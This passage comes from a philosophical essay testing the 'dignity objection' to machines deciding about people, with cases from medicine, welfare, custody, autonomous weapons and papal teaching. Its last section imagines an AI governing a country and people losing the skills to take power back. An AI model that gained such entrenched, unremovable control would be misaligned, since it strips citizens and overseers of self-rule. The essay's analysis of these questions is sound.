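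Participants rated from 1 to 5 how much the decider had treated them with dignity and respect, and how much it had dehumanised them, for instance by treating them as an object. The average ratings were as follows.

| Decision | Respect, human | Respect, AI | Dehumanisation, human | Dehumanisation, AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis made | 3.69 | 3.39 | 2.50 | 3.17 |
| No diagnosis | 3.55 | 3.14 | 2.78 | 3.26 |
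| Kidney or ventilator given | 3.55 | 3.37 | 2.62 | 3.31 |
| Kidney or ventilator refused | 3.06 | 2.80 | 3.01 | 3.52 |

The respect ratings don't fit the idea that participants shared the dignity objection. If they did, one would expect them to care most about who made the decision when their lives depended on the result. For diagnoses, having a human decide made a statistically significant difference to how respected people felt, but the result did not. For the allocation of kidneys and ventilators, the result mattered and the decider made no significant difference. One participant explained, "I felt treated with dignity and respect because I got a good result."

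The dehumanisation ratings fit the objection much better. Participants felt more dehumanised by the AI in every comparison, even when the AI gave them a kidney or ventilator and the human refused them one (3.31 against 3.01). People can apparently feel that a machine has treated them as an object without feeling that it has respected them less than a doctor would. Some thought respect did not apply, including one who wrote, "AI has no feelings so there is no dignity or respect involved."

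Respondents were reacting to imaginary cases, and the word "app" may have made the machine seem trivial. The survey also ended before most people had used a capable chatbot. Still, the results are a reason to doubt that people object more strongly to machine decisions as the stakes rise.

If the objection is limited to decisions that judge a person, it applies to only some of these cases. Formosa and colleagues included items such as past lifestyle choices in the data for some scenarios. A program that ranks patients only by their chances of survival does not judge them, but one that moves a heavy drinker down the list because he brought the illness on himself does. He could fairly want someone to hear his side. In practice the two programs may look the same, since past drinking can also predict whether a new liver will last.

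### Benefits and children

Governments have used software in welfare decisions for decades. The best-known failures involve bad methods as well as a lack of human involvement. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, spread people's annual income evenly over the year and compared it with what they had reported when they claimed benefits. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months and nothing in the next six seemed to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, even when she had truthfully reported no income. The government then demanded money back. A royal commission concluded in 2023 that the scheme had "made many people feel like criminals".

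Many of those debts were false, so nobody needs the dignity objection to condemn the scheme. To test the objection, suppose a program correctly finds that a woman was overpaid A$300 and deducts it from her next payment. Few people would see an indignity in that. Now suppose it correctly concludes that she lied about her income, and sends her a letter saying so and reclaiming the same A$300. She loses no more money, but she now has a reason to want a person to hear her and take responsibility for the accusation. The judgement limit explains this difference better than the other two limits.

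Child custody is a more serious case. Imagine a court that lets a program decide which parent a six-year-old will live with after a divorce. The program chooses the mother, as a careful judge would have done. The decision is meant to serve the child's welfare, not to harm the father, so he has no complaint under the harm limit. A court can change the arrangement later, but it cannot give him back the years he missed. Yet many people would think he should have had a human judge. The judgement limit again offers a reason, because the program has compared him with the mother and found him the worse parent.

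But suppose the program rates both parents equally and chooses the mother because she lives closer to the school. It has not judged the father, but he has lost just as much as if it had. He would probably still want to tell a person that he could move house. So the judgement limit leaves out some people who seem to have the same claim to a hearing as those it includes.

Existing tools have a limited role. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, software scores reports of possible child neglect to help staff decide which families to investigate, but only a human judge can order a child's removal. Parents may still resent the score because it can lead to an investigation.

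### Comparing the limits

The table shows how the three limits apply to these cases, together with the soldier on the hillside and the convicted robber.

| Case | Does the decision aim at harm? | Is it irreversible? | Does it judge a person? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killing the soldier | Yes | Yes | No |
| Sentencing the robber | Yes | Only the time already served | Yes |
| Shocking a heart, or not | No | Yes, if the patient dies | No |
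| Steering in an unavoidable crash | No | Yes, if someone dies | No |
| Allocating the last ventilator | No | Yes, if someone dies | Only if past conduct counts against a patient |
| Correcting a benefit payment | No | No | No |
| Accusing a claimant of fraud | Usually | Partly | Yes |
| Awarding custody | No | Only the time already lost | Often |

The harm limit covers the two cases the objection began with and excludes the defibrillator. Its worst result is that civilians killed in an attack aimed at someone else have no complaint about the machine, because only people whom someone aims to harm can complain. When an army sends an autonomous weapon after a soldier, it aims to harm him but only foresees that the woman next door may die. The limit therefore gives the soldier a complaint but denies one to the woman, although she has done nothing to bring the attack on herself. The harm limit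 also covers an automatic speeding fine, since the fine is meant to hurt. Defenders could reply that such a small indignity hardly matters, but not if they hold that the constraint is absolute.

If the objection were limited to irreversible decisions, it would still rule out defibrillators and emergency brakes. Prison is also a hard case, because a court can release a man whose sentence was wrong but cannot restore the time he has served. If lost time makes a decision irreversible, then nearly every important decision about a person is irreversible, including one to delay a benefit payment by a month. If it doesn't, the objection would allow a machine to send people to prison as long as they could appeal.

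The judgement limit gives the best account of courts, but it leaves out the soldier on the hillside, because his enemies do not blame him for anything. If classing him as a combatant counts as judgement, so does classing a shape on the road as a pedestrian, which a car does. Anyone who relies on this limit needs another objection to autonomous weapons.

Defenders could combine the two better limits and say that the objection applies when a decision either aims at harming a person or passes judgement on him. This covers the soldier, the robber, the claimant accused of fraud and the father found to be the worse parent, but still allows doctors to use defibrillators. The two limits need a common reason, or combining them will seem arbitrary. Perhaps the reason is that in each case somebody acts against a person because of what he is or has done, so he can ask "Why me?" and expect an answer about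 himself. A pedestrian hit by a skidding car could expect only an explanation of why the car failed to avoid her.

That is close to what Nagel required of attackers, and it has the same difficulty. A well-designed weapon responds to facts about the soldier, so defenders of the objection still have to show why he is owed a response from a person.

### A pope and a technology company

Pope Leo XIV supports the irreversibility limit in his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, an authoritative letter on Catholic teaching that he released on 25 May 2026. In paragraph 198, quoted in *Magnifica Humanitas and Warfare in the Age of AI* (2026), a guide from the US Catholic bishops (USCCB), he writes that nobody may entrust "lethal or otherwise irreversible decisions" to artificial systems. He argues that moral judgement is more than calculation because it involves conscience, personal responsibility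 and recognition of the other as a person.

Human Rights Watch's *Vatican Urges Strict Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in War* (2026) interprets this as an argument from dignity. It adds that Leo's predecessor, Francis, also thought that surrendering lethal decisions to algorithms degrades human dignity. Francis said in 2024 that "no machine should ever choose to take the life of a human being".

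Pope Leo thinks that any technology that lets people attack without seeing a human face lowers the moral threshold of conflict. This would count against artillery and remotely flown drones as well as autonomous weapons, a consequence that embarrasses many campaigners but that Leo can accept. Gulf Today's *No AI algorithm can make war morally acceptable, says Pope Leo* (2026) reports that he wrote that no algorithm can make war morally acceptable and called the theory of just war outdated. He therefore does not have to explain why artillery is acceptable if autonomous weapons are not.

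The word "irreversible" causes more trouble. The bishops apply the paragraph to weapons, and in war "irreversible" adds little to "lethal". Outside war, a literal reading would forbid automated defibrillators, since a decision to withhold a shock can be irreversible. Leo presumably did not intend that, and his reason does not require it, because recognising a dangerous heart rhythm takes no conscience. Deciding whether a claimant lied does seem to take conscience and some recognition of her as a person, even though a tribunal can later reverse the decision. His reason therefore supports keeping machines from making moral judgements, whether or not those judgements can be reversed.

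Read more charitably, he means moral decisions, and singles out the irreversible ones because nobody can correct them afterwards. That would fit courts well, since a defendant can appeal from a machine to a judge. But only mistakes need correcting, and killing the soldier on the hillside is not a mistake under the law of war. Because the soldier's death is irreversible, it is more important to decide correctly, but that doesn't show that a person has to decide.

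A co-founder of the AI company Anthropic was among the experts at the encyclical's presentation. Three months earlier, Anthropic had refused to let the US military use its models in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to be able to use the models "for any lawful purpose", according to Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026). Anthropic gave reasons for its refusal other than the Pope's principle.

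In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that today's most advanced systems are "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons", and that using them would endanger American troops and civilians. He added that without proper oversight the weapons could not exercise the critical judgement of trained soldiers, and that the necessary safeguards do not exist today. He did not mention dignity, and he allowed that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense". He also said Anthropic had offered to help make them more reliable. A later company statement quoted by TechCentral.ie (2026) also gives unreliability as its first reason.

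Amodei's remark about judgement sounds a little like Asaro, but Asaro thinks that no level of accuracy would entitle a machine to decide, whereas Amodei describes a shortcoming that better systems and proper oversight might remove. He objects more fundamentally to mass surveillance of Americans, which he calls incompatible with democratic values even where current law allows it. Anthropic was willing to object on principle, then, but did not do so for weapons. If its engineers and the Pentagon solved the problems Amodei lists, his stated reasons would no longer protect the soldier on the hillside, though the Pope's reasons would still apply.

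### Government by a highly capable AI

Suppose an AI sets a country's taxes, budget and laws more wisely than any parliament, and never violates anyone's rights. It kills nobody, and human judges still try criminals. Many citizens would dislike living under it and might say it offended their dignity. The three limits barely apply to this case, since most laws neither aim to harm people nor judge individuals, and a legislature can usually repeal them.

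These citizens are partly troubled by legitimacy, which is whether a ruler has the right to rule and exercises power properly. The philosopher Seth Lazar separates the questions of what power is for, how people exercise it and who is entitled to exercise it. Good laws settle only the first. In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, he argues that reasonably competent members of a political community must be able to find out whether those with power over them have proper authority and use it legitimately. The powerful fail this requirement if they rely on software they cannot explain, even if every decision is good.

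A wise general who seized power would lack authority just as a machine that did the same would, and he could be just as secretive, so the complaint does not depend on whether the ruler is a machine. By contrast, voters might authorise an AI to set interest rates and publish its reasoning, and they could replace it if they were dissatisfied. This would be much like an independent central bank, and it is hard to see whose dignity it would violate.

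John Tasioulas, a philosopher at Oxford, gives a reason to care about self-rule even when an expert would govern better. In his 2022 essay *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics*, he criticises the habit of judging AI only by how well it satisfies people's preferences. He wants an ethics that recognises many values, covers procedures as well as outcomes, and makes people's own participation central. On this view, citizens who receive excellent laws from a machine lose something valuable, because they no longer debate and decide for themselves how to live together.

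The loss of participation differs from the wrong that the dignity objection describes, because citizens bear it together, while the soldier's complaint is his alone. It also comes in degrees. People already leave many decisions to officials they did not elect, and they can accept a little less participation in exchange for better hospitals without degrading themselves.

Dignity becomes relevant if the government treats its citizens as unfit to run their own lives. In an essay of 1793, Kant called a paternal government, which cares for its subjects as a father cares for young children, the greatest despotism imaginable. Similarly, the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving did not object to a care robot that lays out a patient's medicine, but thought a robot that forced her to take it would deny her the right to decide for herself. This objection applies to humans too, since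 a nurse who forced her would do the same and Kant was writing about human rulers. Someone might even find the machine less insulting, since a king ranks above his subjects, whereas an AI need not place any citizen above another. That advantage would disappear if a company or a small group of officials controlled the AI.

A machine may still be harder to remove than a king. The commission warned that people who leave complex tasks such as surgery and driving to technology lose the skills they would need to take them back. Legislators who had not drafted a budget in thirty years could lose their skills too. Voters might keep the legal right to dismiss the AI long after people had lost the ability to govern without it, and their children would inherit an arrangement they had never agreed to. The word "irreversible" fits this danger better than it fits the defibrillator's decisions, because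 citizens who can no longer take back power have lost self-rule even if all their laws are good.
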